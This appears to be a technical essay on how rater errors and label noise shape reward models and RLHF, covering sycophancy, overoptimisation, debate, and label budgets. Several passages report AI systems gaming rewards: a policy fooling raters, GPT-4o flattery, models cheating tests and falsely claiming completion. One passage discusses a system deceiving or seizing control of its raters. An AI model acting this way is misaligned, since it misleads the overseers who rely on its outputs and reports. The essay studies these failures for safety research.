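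Wu measured how often language models acting as raters give in to pushback. After a model had chosen the better of two replies, Wu told it that the other reply was much better and that it should reconsider. Across 13 models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. When Wu instead calmly presented the wrong choice as the model's own, most models corrected it almost every time, so confusion doesn't explain the result. A panel of such models would offer little protection against this error, since nearly all of them would give in in the same direction. The models date mostly from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may give in less often. The experiment measures deference to the person questioning the rater, which differs from a human rater's preference for answers that flatter the user.

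Raters plausibly share a bias towards confident answers, but the evidence for this is thinner. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that people without expertise can judge an expert's trustworthiness from surface features such as tone and confidence. This works if experts sound less sure when they know less. If a language model sounds equally sure whether it is right or wrong, the same habit will mislead most raters on the same answers. An experimenter could measure the effect by writing a confident and a hesitant version of each answer and checking how often the change of tone alone changes which answer raters choose.

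UK AISI also asks whether pooling raters' judgements, weighting them by confidence, or letting raters discuss an item would improve the labels. Pooling doesn't help with misleading items, and weighting by confidence may make the result worse if the raters who get them wrong are also the most confident. Discussion might do better, because even when each rater has a 90% chance of error, a panel of eleven has a 69% chance of including at least one person who sees the right answer. That person could then explain the mistake to the others instead of being outvoted.

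## Whether optimising human ratings teaches the raters' errors

A fixed dataset contains only the misleading answers someone happened to write. A policy in training keeps writing new answers and repeats those that earn reward, so it can find rater errors that nobody knew about.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a powerful enough system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the people who gave them. The argument is item 20 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. It begins with the claim that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". If they tend to overrate confident answers, for example, a learner that predicts ratings well will pick up this tendency, because copying it improves the predictions. A system that searches hard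 for the highest-rated output will then find answers that raters overrate.

Other items on the list add that a system can also get high ratings by deceiving or replacing the raters, and that training won't correct the problem by itself. Training corrects a system's false beliefs about the world because those beliefs lead to failed predictions, but when raters approve of a bad answer, there is no comparable failure to train on.

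### Whether tolerance of noise answers the argument

Rolnick and colleagues found that networks can learn from data in which wrong labels far outnumber right ones, but no single wrong label in their experiments was more common than the right one. Sceptics infer from this work that biased ratings should reduce performance only slightly. Yudkowsky's argument, however, concerns questions on which most raters choose the wrong answer, a case the experiments did not test.

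The weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues are more relevant, because their labels came from a weaker model with systematic faults. On a rough reading of their graphs for language tasks, the weak model was right 60% of the time, and the strong model agreed with about 90% of its right labels and 70% of its wrong ones. Out of every 100 questions, then, the strong model got 6 wrong that its supervisor had labelled correctly and 28 wrong that its supervisor had also got wrong, so it shared most of its errors with its supervisor. It may not have learned them from the supervisor, since both models tend to get hard questions wrong. Stronger student models agreed with wrong labels less often. However, when the supervisor's errors were easy to predict, a strong model copied them heavily, and this is the case Yudkowsky has in mind.

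Sceptics also doubt that a language model would learn to predict raters. Paul Christiano pointed out in 2015 that a system that labels pictures could either predict what a person would say or apply the person's concept of an apple. The two methods agree on ordinary pictures. But if the picture shows a note offering $100 for the label "apple", a system that predicts people might answer "apple". A language model learns human concepts from a vast amount of text before anyone rates its outputs, and the ratings then adjust it only slightly, so it may apply those concepts instead of predicting the raters.

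Yudkowsky's defenders answer that the same text is full of bribery, flattery and bluffing, which makes raters' weaknesses easy to learn. In any case, a policy can exploit raters without a model of them. If it occasionally produces an answer that raters overrate, the rewards will make such answers more common.

### A small mistake under strong optimisation

Suppose raters reward right answers 90% of the time. They always reward wrong answers that contain a convincing fallacy, which make up 5% of the wrong answers the policy writes, and never reward the rest. The false positive rate is 5% and the false negative rate is 10%, so J is 0.85, close to the 1 of a perfect check. But answers with the fallacy get an average reward of 1, while right answers get 0.9, so the policy maximises its average reward by always using the fallacy.

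Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for where training ends up when a penalty holds the policy near its starting point:

new probability of an output ∝ starting probability × e^(k·reward)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and k is the strength of the optimisation, equal to 1/β, where β is the penalty strength from the earlier section. The table applies the formula to a policy that starts out right half the time. The last column gives the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become, averaged over the outputs the policy now writes.

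| k | Right answers | Ordinary wrong answers | Fallacy | Average recorded reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 0.48 | 0 |
| 1 | 69% | 27% | 4% | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 91% | 1% | 8% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| 50 | 12% | 0% | 88% | 0.99 | 2.97 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0% | 99.9% | 1.00 | 3.68 |

Accuracy peaks near k = 5 and then falls, while the recorded reward keeps rising. Without a penalty, k can grow without limit and the policy converges on the fallacy. The early improvement depends on the large gap in reward between 0 and 0.9. The decline depends on the small gap between 0.9 and 1, so it comes late, and a developer who stops early may never see it.

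The result of strong optimisation therefore depends on whether any wrong answer the optimiser can find earns more reward than the right one. An average such as J can't show whether such an answer exists. If raters accepted the fallacy 85% of the time, right answers would win at every value of k.

The outcome also depends on why raters reject right answers. The example assumes that every right answer has the same 10% chance of being rejected. If raters always rejected one unfamiliar format and accepted the rest, the policy could learn to avoid that format, as Egashira and colleagues' models did. Its right answers would then always earn a reward of 1, as the fallacy does, and the fallacy would level off at about 5% of outputs. The danger is greatest on questions where raters sometimes reject even the best honest answer.

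### What policies have learned from ratings

In an early case from 2017, OpenAI researchers used human ratings to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked to the raters like a grasp.

In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues measured how results change as optimisation gets stronger. They trained policies to summarise text, using a penalty to limit optimisation and varying its strength. As they weakened the penalty, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose and then fell, a pattern researchers call overoptimisation. Some of the most heavily optimised summaries contained tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp".

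Leo Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted a curve to the effect in 2022. A large reward model stood in for the human raters and supplied the gold reward, and smaller models trained on its labels served as the proxy. For best-of-N sampling, the gain in gold reward followed

gain = d·(a − b·d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance it is back to zero. Larger proxies held up for longer.

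These experiments measure the gap between a reward model and its raters, whereas Yudkowsky's argument concerns the gap between the raters and the truth, so they don't test it directly. Stiennon and colleagues judged summaries by people's preferences, so a summary that fooled people counted as a good one. The ensembles of reward models described earlier wouldn't remove a bias that all the models had learned from the same raters.

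In 2024, Wen and colleagues used RLHF to train language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each output was correct. Training made the outputs more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. Since accuracy didn't improve, people must also have accepted more wrong outputs in total, which wouldn't have happened if training had only removed the obvious mistakes and left the subtle ones. Raters with more time might have caught more of the wrong outputs, though developers also pay raters to work quickly.

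### Agreement with the user

Researchers have closely studied one error that raters share, a preference for answers that agree with the user. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises an analysis of HH-RLHF by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model became excessively flattering.

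Shapira and colleagues ask when training makes this worse. They define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Under weak optimisation, it increases if agreeing replies earn a higher average reward than corrections. Suppose every agreeing reply earns the same reward and every correction earns slightly less. Under the formula, training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(k·gap), where gap is the difference between the two rewards. If k·gap is 1, a policy that agreed with false beliefs 20% of the time will do so 40% of the time, but one that agreed 1% of the time will reach only 2.7%. A model that rarely agrees with false beliefs at the start is therefore hard to make sycophantic in this way. Strong optimisation is less predictable, because a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even if agreeing replies earn less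 on average.

Most raters can prefer agreeing replies even when corrections have the higher average reward. Under Bradley–Terry, the average reward gap between agreeing replies and corrections is the average log-odds that the agreeing reply wins. Suppose the agreeing reply wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be absurd. The log-odds are 0.41 and −4.60, which average −0.09 across the ten pairs, so the reward slightly favours correction. To predict the effect of training, a developer has to know how strong raters' preferences are as well as which reply most raters prefer.

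To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a false belief from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then used best-of-N to choose among ordinary replies. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the others.

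The experiment supports the claim that a biased reward produces a biased policy. It doesn't establish that raters caused the bias, because a reward model that lacks the relevant facts could also give a higher score to a wrong answer that sounds helpful. The reward favoured the correction on the remaining 60 to 70% of prompts, so the effect on overall sycophancy depends on how large the reward gaps are as well as how common. A model trained with full reinforcement learning was still more sycophantic than its counterpart without it, as we would expect from the theory if the prompts where the reward favours agreement outweigh the rest.

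Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief. In the simple case above, the penalty exactly cancels the reward gap. But the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement and has to know which of the users' beliefs are false. The researchers also warn that a policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors. They suggest, but haven't tested, that raters who judge replies to their own prompts may make the problem worse because they share the prompts' misconceptions.

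### Holding the policy back and asking again

In the example of the fallacy, a developer could keep the policy near its best by limiting the KL divergence to about 0.6. The developer can't choose this limit from the recorded reward, because the reward keeps rising as the divergence grows. To find the limit, the developer needs a sample of outputs checked by someone more reliable than the raters.

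How well a limit works also depends on how often the starting model commits the fallacy. In the table, the fallacy starts at one output in 40 and becomes as common as right answers at k = 30. If it started at one output in a billion, it would reach that point at k = 200, so making the fallacy 25 million times rarer increases the optimisation needed by less than seven times. In practice, rarity protects more than this formula implies, because a policy that never writes the fallacy is never rewarded for it.

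Such a penalty can't by itself rule out outlandish tactics, such as threatening or bribing raters, because threats and promises are common in the text that language models learn from. Sceptics hope that the penalty will at least do this, but the tactics are more likely absent because they don't work, since raters know that the model can neither hurt nor pay them.

Fresh labels on the policy's new outputs help when the reward model misjudges behaviour it was not trained on. Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training, so that the reward model could learn how raters judged new behaviour. When they used only comparisons collected at the start, one policy for the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. Raters could see at once that this was wrong, but raters who fall for the fallacy will approve of it again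 in every new batch.

Fresh labels may still help if the policy repeats a trick so often that people notice. A rater who sees the same fallacy in nine out of ten answers may start checking for it, and the flattery in GPT-4o was obvious enough for OpenAI to withdraw the update. Other errors can go unnoticed even when the policy repeats them often. Raters rarely look up citations, so a policy can earn reward for inventing plausible ones. If raters and developers all believe the same falsehood, none of them will notice when the policy learns to repeat it.

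### Designing for raters who are sometimes wrong

Developers can also try to help raters judge better. UK AISI describes two ways to do this when the model may know more than its raters. Another model can assist the rater, or two models can debate the answer while the rater judges. Both have had encouraging results, but Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) qualify some of them in *Confirmation Bias*. They reanalysed earlier work on simple methods of this kind and found that the raters probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

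Hilton and Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, look for a form of debate that works even if the judge makes systematic errors. They assume that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones. One model, Alice, argues for a claim, and another, Bob, argues against it. Whenever the debate depends on a human's answer to a question, Bob may replace that answer with his own, as long as his rule for choosing such questions covers at most a share ε of them. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice wins only if she has an argument that survives any set of errors of that size, so Bob can defeat a case that rests entirely on one human judgement.

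The developer holds Bob to a consistent rule by freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Cliff decides which questions Bob may answer, and the developer checks on a random sample that Cliff doesn't select too many. This requires Cliff to anticipate a great deal, and Hilton and Irving don't yet have a way to avoid that.

They also point out that the meaning of ε depends on which questions the developer counts. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but debaters in training could learn to steer towards that 1%. Similarly, the policy in the table went from making a mistake in 2.5% of its outputs to making it in nearly all of them. A developer could instead count the questions that come up in actual debates, but would then have to assume that people are rarely wrong about those, however strange they become.

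A possibly more serious difficulty, raised in a comment on the proposal, is that any single argument touches only a tiny share of all possible questions, so Bob might be able to overrule every answer that bears on it and defeat even a sound argument. The commenter also asks how anyone could measure ε without knowing the true answers. One suggestion in reply is to have larger teams of experts recheck a sample. Another is to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly, though an ε chosen this way would not be based on how often people err.

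Irving notes elsewhere that debate is a faster way to carry out a much larger computation that consults people at many points. If those people are systematically biased, the computation may be unsafe before anyone trains a debater.

### Errors that reviewers miss

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), all at the UK AI Security Institute, apply a version of Yudkowsky's argument to a plan that AI companies take seriously, in which AI systems would do much of the research needed to make their successors safe and people would review it. They assume that the systems are not secretly trying to sabotage the work, but argue that the safety assessments could still be badly wrong, because much of the research consists of judgements that people get systematically wrong, such as how far a result from a small test model applies to a much more capable one.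 Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers catch.

Training that removes only obvious errors makes review less informative, but it doesn't make the research worse. Suppose 1,000 pieces of research contain 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They miss 26 errors. If training then removes nine tenths of the obvious errors, 8 obvious and 20 subtle ones remain, and reviewers miss about 19. They now miss two thirds of the errors, up from a quarter, but fewer errors reach the final assessment. The research gets worse only if training also creates subtle errors, as it seems to have done in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

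Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect more hidden errors. AI systems make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as putting the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. AI systems also produce research faster than people can read it. Copies of the same model tend to share mistakes, so ten papers that rest on one false assumption may look like ten independent pieces of evidence.

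The paper offers little direct evidence that reviewers are already missing such errors. It reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29%, but these are cases that someone caught. The argument about safety research is more worrying. In most fields, later experiments expose mistakes that reviewers missed, but a wrong safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

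### From flattery to catastrophe

Yudkowsky's argument is sound as a conditional claim. If raters consistently reward some kind of wrong answer more than the right one, and the policy can produce it, enough optimisation will teach the policy to produce it. The argument doesn't establish how many questions are like this or how much optimisation it takes. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary RLHF is sometimes enough, while Shapira and colleagues' suggest that many questions are safe.

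Killing the raters requires more than learning their errors. Reinforcement learning can't strengthen behaviour that the policy never tries, and no policy gets thousands of attempts at seizing control of its raters. A system would have to work out that seizing control would increase its reward, and then pursue reward strongly enough to act. Item 20 assumes such a system when it refers to perfectly maximising ratings. In item 16 of the same list, Yudkowsky denies that training on a target reliably produces a system that pursues that target. Item 20 is therefore best read as an objection to the plan of building a system that seeks only human approval, on the grounds that developers would not be safe even if they succeeded.

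Experiments can test the milder claim if someone better informed than the raters judges the results. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that specialists can judge and other people can't. An experimenter could train policies on non-specialists' ratings at several strengths of optimisation, then see at what strength the specialists' approval starts to fall while the non-specialists' is still rising.

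## Whether to buy more labels or cleaner ones

Specialists who can catch a convincing mistake usually charge more than raters who miss it, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between many cheap labels and fewer, more accurate ones. If the errors are random, the choice depends mainly on prices and error rates, but if raters share their errors, it also depends on the size of the budget.

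### Three votes or three items

Suppose raters err 25% of the time, independently of one another. A majority vote of three is wrong if all three raters err or exactly two do:

0.25³ + 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 = 0.156

Voting cuts the error rate from 25% to 15.6%, but it uses three labels on one item, when the developer could have labeled three different items once each. By the noise factor, a label with a 25% flip rate is worth (1 − 2 × 0.25)², or 0.25 clean labels, so three items labeled once are worth 0.75. The single voted label is worth (1 − 2 × 0.156)², or 0.47, so voting loses more than a third of the information.

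*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) likewise recommends labeling many examples once when examples are cheap and labels are expensive, provided the raters are good enough. But some examples are expensive to prepare. A new programming problem, for instance, needs unit tests before anyone can judge a solution to it. If preparing an example costs as much as c labels, the price of one label buys 0.25/(1 + c) clean labels with single labeling and 0.47/(3 + c) with triple labeling. Triple labeling buys more when c exceeds about 1.25.

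| Error rate of one rater | Error rate after three votes | Item cost, in labels, above which triple labeling wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 4.1 |
| 20% | 10.4% | 1.7 |
| 25% | 15.6% | 1.25 |
| 30% | 21.6% | 0.97 |
| 40% | 35.2% | 0.68 |

Repeat labels become worthwhile sooner when raters are noisier. *ActiveLab* (2023) reports the same tendency in an experiment where an algorithm requested labels in batches of 100. One version could label only new examples, while the other could also relabel old ones. The accuracy gap between them grew as the raters got noisier. However, the pool held only 1,500 unlabeled examples, so new items were scarcer than they are for a developer who can sample answers from a model.

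A developer can get the same majority vote more cheaply by asking for the third label only when the first two disagree. At a 25% error rate this happens on 37.5% of items, so the vote takes an average of 2.4 labels per item. Voting is then a better use of money than labeling more items once each if getting a new item, before labeling, costs more than 0.54 times as much as a label. Recording how the vote split also helps a little, because a 3–0 result is more reliable than a 2–1. A learner that uses the split can get up to 0.52 clean labels' worth of information from three votes.

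A label from an expert who errs only 5% of the time is worth 0.81 clean labels, or about 3.2 ordinary ones. If items are free, it is therefore worth buying at up to 3.2 times the price of an ordinary label. If each item costs as much as one ordinary label, the limit rises to about 5.5 times, because the developer needs fewer items. The ordinary raters' error rate matters even more. With free items, an expert label is worth 20 labels from raters who err 40% of the time, but only 1.3 from raters who err 10% of the time.

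Experts correct more errors when they check the labels most likely to be wrong, as *Clean or Annotate* (2021) proposes. If half of the labels they check are wrong, an expert with a 5% error rate reduces the number of errors by 45 per 100 checks. If 25% of all labels are wrong, checking at random reduces it by only 20.

### When a bigger budget changes the answer

Averaging more labels doesn't remove the errors that raters share, so cheap labels can be a bad buy at any price. Take the developer who wants to know whether users prefer answers with an example, and whose raters like examples enough to bias the average label by 0.1. Suppose a rater's label costs $0.10, while an expert's costs $1 and has no bias. The table gives the expected squared error of the average.

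| Budget | All spent on raters | All spent on experts |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.015 | 0.050 |
| $90 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| $1,000 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| $10,000 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |

Below $90 the raters are the better buy, and above $90 the experts are.

The developer can do better still by combining the two. Experts relabel some of the items that raters labeled, and the developer subtracts the average difference between the raters' labels and the experts' from the raters' result. In this example the two groups disagree on only 5% of items, so the difference varies much less than the labels do and takes few expert labels to measure. With $1,000, spending about $580 on experts and $420 on raters gives roughly half the squared error of spending everything on experts. The advantage disappears if the groups disagree on a quarter of the items, because the difference then varies as much as the expert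 labels.

*Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) treats several labels from the same expert as equivalent to labels from a pool of annotators, so a small project doesn't need to recruit more experts. But asking the same person again reveals only mistakes that change from one occasion to the next.

### Ten weak labels for the price of one good one

A similar switch from quantity to quality occurs when language models learn from the labels. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, priced each correct label at $1 and each weak one at $0.10. A language model with half a billion parameters produced the weak labels. The student, Llama-3 8B, trained first on weak labels and then on correct ones to answer yes-or-no questions adapted from standard language tests.

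The student did best with only weak labels at budgets of $64 or less, with a mixture of weak and correct labels from $256 to just under $1,024, and with only correct labels at $1,024 or more. The next table gives the best accuracy at each budget, averaged over three tasks.

| Budget | Accuracy | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 63% | 100% |
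| $65 | 70% | 75% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | 0% |

The last column shows weak labels as a share of all labels. Their share of the spending was smaller because they are so cheap. With a $257 budget, weak labels made up 90% of the total but took just under half of the money. With a $1,025 budget, they took about 4% of it.

Adding two solved examples to each prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 points at the same budget, apparently because the examples showed the student what the task was. It hardly mattered whether their labels were correct. Accuracy varied by 1 to 7 points between repeated runs, so only the larger gains are convincing, but the examples cost almost nothing.

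If the weak labels had contained only random errors, they would have been the better buy far more often. At a tenth of the price, a noisy label is the better buy at any budget if its noise factor is below 10, which means a flip rate below 34%. In a further test on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the weak labels were wrong 30% of the time, so by this calculation they should have been the better buy at every budget. Instead, GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy after training on ten correct examples, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepts.

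Two explanations are plausible, and both may be true. The student may have copied the weak model's mistakes, as in other weak-to-strong experiments. It may also already know most of the answers from pretraining, so that a few correct examples are enough to show it what to report. Mallen and Belrose favour the second explanation for their tasks. They also found that Llama-3 70B needed fewer correct labels than the 8B version, so cleaner labels may become the better choice at smaller budgets as models get larger.

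This complicates the use of small models to plan label purchases. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes work that uses small models to decide how to divide a labeling budget between two stages of training, and finds divisions that also suit larger models. A developer who used the same approach to choose between weak and correct labels might buy too many weak ones.

The prices in the experiment are arbitrary, though the pattern changed little when weak labels cost $0.50 or $0.01. They also exclude the cost of training the weak labeler, which used 8,000 correct labels of its own. At $1 each, those labels would have exceeded almost every budget in the experiment, so the weak model is best seen as a stand-in for cheap human raters. Mallen and Belrose add that reinforcement learning may behave differently, because the policy also has to produce good answers before anyone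 can reward them.

### Better raters or easier comparisons

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) varied the quality and quantity of preference labels in more than 12,000 runs. They used an existing reward model to simulate the raters and to supply the gold reward. In one set of runs, they used 40,000 comparisons and varied the error rate from 5% to 38%. In a second set, they kept the raters the same, with an error rate of roughly a third by their formula, and varied the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 40,000. They then tested combinations of different error rates and numbers of comparisons.

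According to the noise factor, 40,000 labels are equivalent to about 32,000 clean ones at a 5% error rate, but only about 2,300 at 38%. This roughly 14-fold drop is larger than the eightfold range in the number of labels. The factor probably exaggerates the damage here, because the simulated raters erred mostly on close pairs.

A developer with noisy labels can try a different training method before paying for better raters. Besides the usual Bradley–Terry model, Sun and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers to score the answers. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but the classifiers' performance fell less as errors became more common and improved more consistently as the number of labels grew.

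The error rate also depends on which answers raters compare. If the true scores of the answers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, raters choose the better answer in 67.5% of random pairs. If the standard deviation is 2, the same raters choose it in 77.8%. Sun and colleagues widened the gaps in quality by pairing answers to different prompts, and this produced better reward models, especially when the answers to each prompt were similar in quality. A reward model can score any two texts on one scale, but a person may not be able to say whether a recipe is a better answer to one request than a poem is to another.

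Another way to widen the gap is to sample N answers to a prompt and pair the best with either the worst or a random one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that a larger N makes each comparison clearer but leaves fewer comparisons between middling answers, which the reward model also has to rank. They recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when generating answers is the main expense. They assume that someone can always identify the best of the N answers. Finding the best of eight is more work for a human rater than choosing between two, so a large N may also raise the price of a label.

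### Twelve million pairs that added almost nothing

The largest test of quantity against quality comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a set of reward models from the company Skywork AI. The researchers collected 40 million comparisons from public sources. People checked a small part under strict rules, and language models then checked more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. Reward models and language models checked most of the data without people. After all the checking, 26 million pairs remained.

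In tests on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, training on 12 million additional unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting reward model, while training on checked pairs kept improving it. After training on 1.8% of the checked mixture, or about 290,000 pairs, an 8-billion-parameter reward model outperformed the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion parameters.

Random errors can't easily explain why the unchecked pairs were so useless. Even with 40% of labels flipped at random, 12 million pairs would be as useful as 480,000 clean ones. Shared errors are a more likely cause, because Liu and colleagues had moved all the pairs with human labels into the first stage. That left the unchecked pairs with only automatic labels, and automatic labelers tend to make the same mistakes. The model may also have learned nothing new from many of the pairs. The experiment can't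 separate these explanations, because checking changed both which pairs were in the data and how many labels were right.

A smaller experiment varied the information and procedure given to the human checkers. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 across the benchmarks. Adding pairs checked by people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised this average by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when the checkers also had notes on what a good answer to each request should contain, and 3.2 points when they followed the full procedure, which required them to look up facts in a search engine and have code run before judging it.

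The same people worked under all three conditions but on different sets of pairs, and differences between the sets alone moved scores by up to 0.6 points. Those differences could explain the gain of 0.4 but not the gain of 3.2. Having language models filter the data without human examples added only 0.1 points. A developer may therefore be able to get cleaner labels from the same raters, although raters who look things up will label fewer pairs per hour.

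### Deleting doubtful labels or flipping them

Developers can also clean labels automatically, by finding the doubtful ones and then deleting or reversing them. Liu and colleagues improved the reward model by reversing the pairs they had discarded and adding them back. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) usually got better results from deletion than from reversal.

A short calculation shows how both can be right. If errors are random and the learner gives every label the same weight, a dataset is worth about

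(right labels − wrong labels)² / total labels

clean labels. Suppose a filter flags 2,500 labels out of 10,000, and 15% of the other 7,500 are wrong.

| Share of flagged labels that are wrong | Keep them | Delete them | Flip them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,756 | 3,675 | 2,756 |
| 60% | 2,256 | 3,675 | 3,306 |
| 80% | 1,406 | 3,675 | 4,556 |

Flipping flagged labels works better than deleting them only if at least two thirds of them are wrong. A less accurate filter can still be useful for deletion. Liu and colleagues used human-checked examples to guide their filter, so it may have reached the two-thirds threshold more often than a filter without such examples.

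Yeh and Li compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. They trained Llama3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and measured its gold reward with a separate reward model. The table shows six of the methods.

| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Delete if most of six reward models object | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
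| Flip if most of six reward models object | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Delete if all six reward models object | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Delete if GPT-4o objects | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Flip if GPT-4o objects | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Keep the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Only majority-vote deletion raised the reward on all four datasets. Five of the methods had both a deleting and a flipping version. Across the four datasets, the deleting versions beat no cleaning in 13 of 20 cases, and the flipping versions did so in 3 of 20. With other base models, majority-vote deletion still helped every model on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but it lowered the reward for two of the five models on UltraFeedback and for three on HelpSteer2.

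Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority had flagged. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them. Reversing the label on such a pair achieves nothing. Part of the benefit of deleting flagged pairs may therefore come from removing bad prompts rather than wrong labels.

In the table's PKU-SafeRLHF results, deleting the pairs that most of the six reward models reject raised the reward by a third, but deleting only the pairs that all six reject cut it by half. This is hard to explain, because the second set is a subset of the first, and its labels are the most likely to be wrong. Either the results vary greatly between training runs or the remaining pairs interact in some unexpected way, and in both cases a single comparison between methods deserves little trust. The gold reward may also favour the winning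 method, because it comes from a model of the same type as the six used for filtering.

A developer should probably try deleting several different shares of the data, because the best share varied in Yeh and Li's tests. They deleted from 10% to 40% with two methods on four datasets. Gold reward was highest at 10% in four of the eight cases and between 20 and 30% in only three, although Yeh and Li conclude that 20 to 30% is best.

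### A small trusted set

Some methods use a few clean labels to learn what errors the noisy ones contain. In an early example, *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) introduced a loss correction that handled severe label noise in image and language tasks. They argued that a small set of clean labels is often easy to get. Their method estimates how often raters record each true class as another, then corrects for these rates. It assumes the rates are the same for every item in a class, which is doubtful for reward labels.

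*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate pair of error rates for each answer. It looks for rates that make the corrected noisy labels resemble the clean labels on similar answers. It then uses these rates to train the reward model with the 2013 loss correction described earlier. The researchers kept 5% of the labels clean and corrupted the rest, with errors more likely on some answers than on others. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model explains. A negative value means the model did worse than guessing the average every time.

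| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Correction of Hendrycks and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Best earlier method without clean labels | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Best earlier method with clean labels | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

How well a method used clean labels mattered more than whether it had them. The best earlier methods did about equally well with and without clean labels, and the 2018 correction did worse than several methods that had no clean labels. When Pan and colleagues replaced the separate error rates with a single rate for all answers, their method's score on HelpSteer fell from 0.34 to 0.10.

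The clean set could also be small. On UltraFeedback, the gains levelled off at about 60% of the full clean set, or 3% of the training data. More clean labels made almost no difference when 5% of the noisy labels were wrong, but a clear difference when 15% were. The better reward models also produced safer policies. Qwen3-8B scored 0.79 on the safety test HarmBench after training against the corrected reward model, and 0.67 after training against the uncorrected one.

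Pan and colleagues don't compare their method with a reward model trained on the clean 5% alone. By the noise factor, the other 95% of the labels hold more information than the clean 5% unless their flip rate exceeds about 38%, so discarding them would normally waste information. But the method was built on an already trained reward model, and Mallen and Belrose's results suggest that a few clean labels can improve such a model considerably. The errors were also simulated, and each label was a rating of a single answer, so comparisons between two answers would need a different version of the method.

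For shared errors, the correction helps only if the clean set covers the items that mislead raters. Even then, it divides by J, so it becomes unstable when J is close to zero. If raters accept 90% of the wrong answers of some kind and reject no right ones, J is 0.1, and dividing by it magnifies any mistake in the estimated rates.

### Repairing the examples

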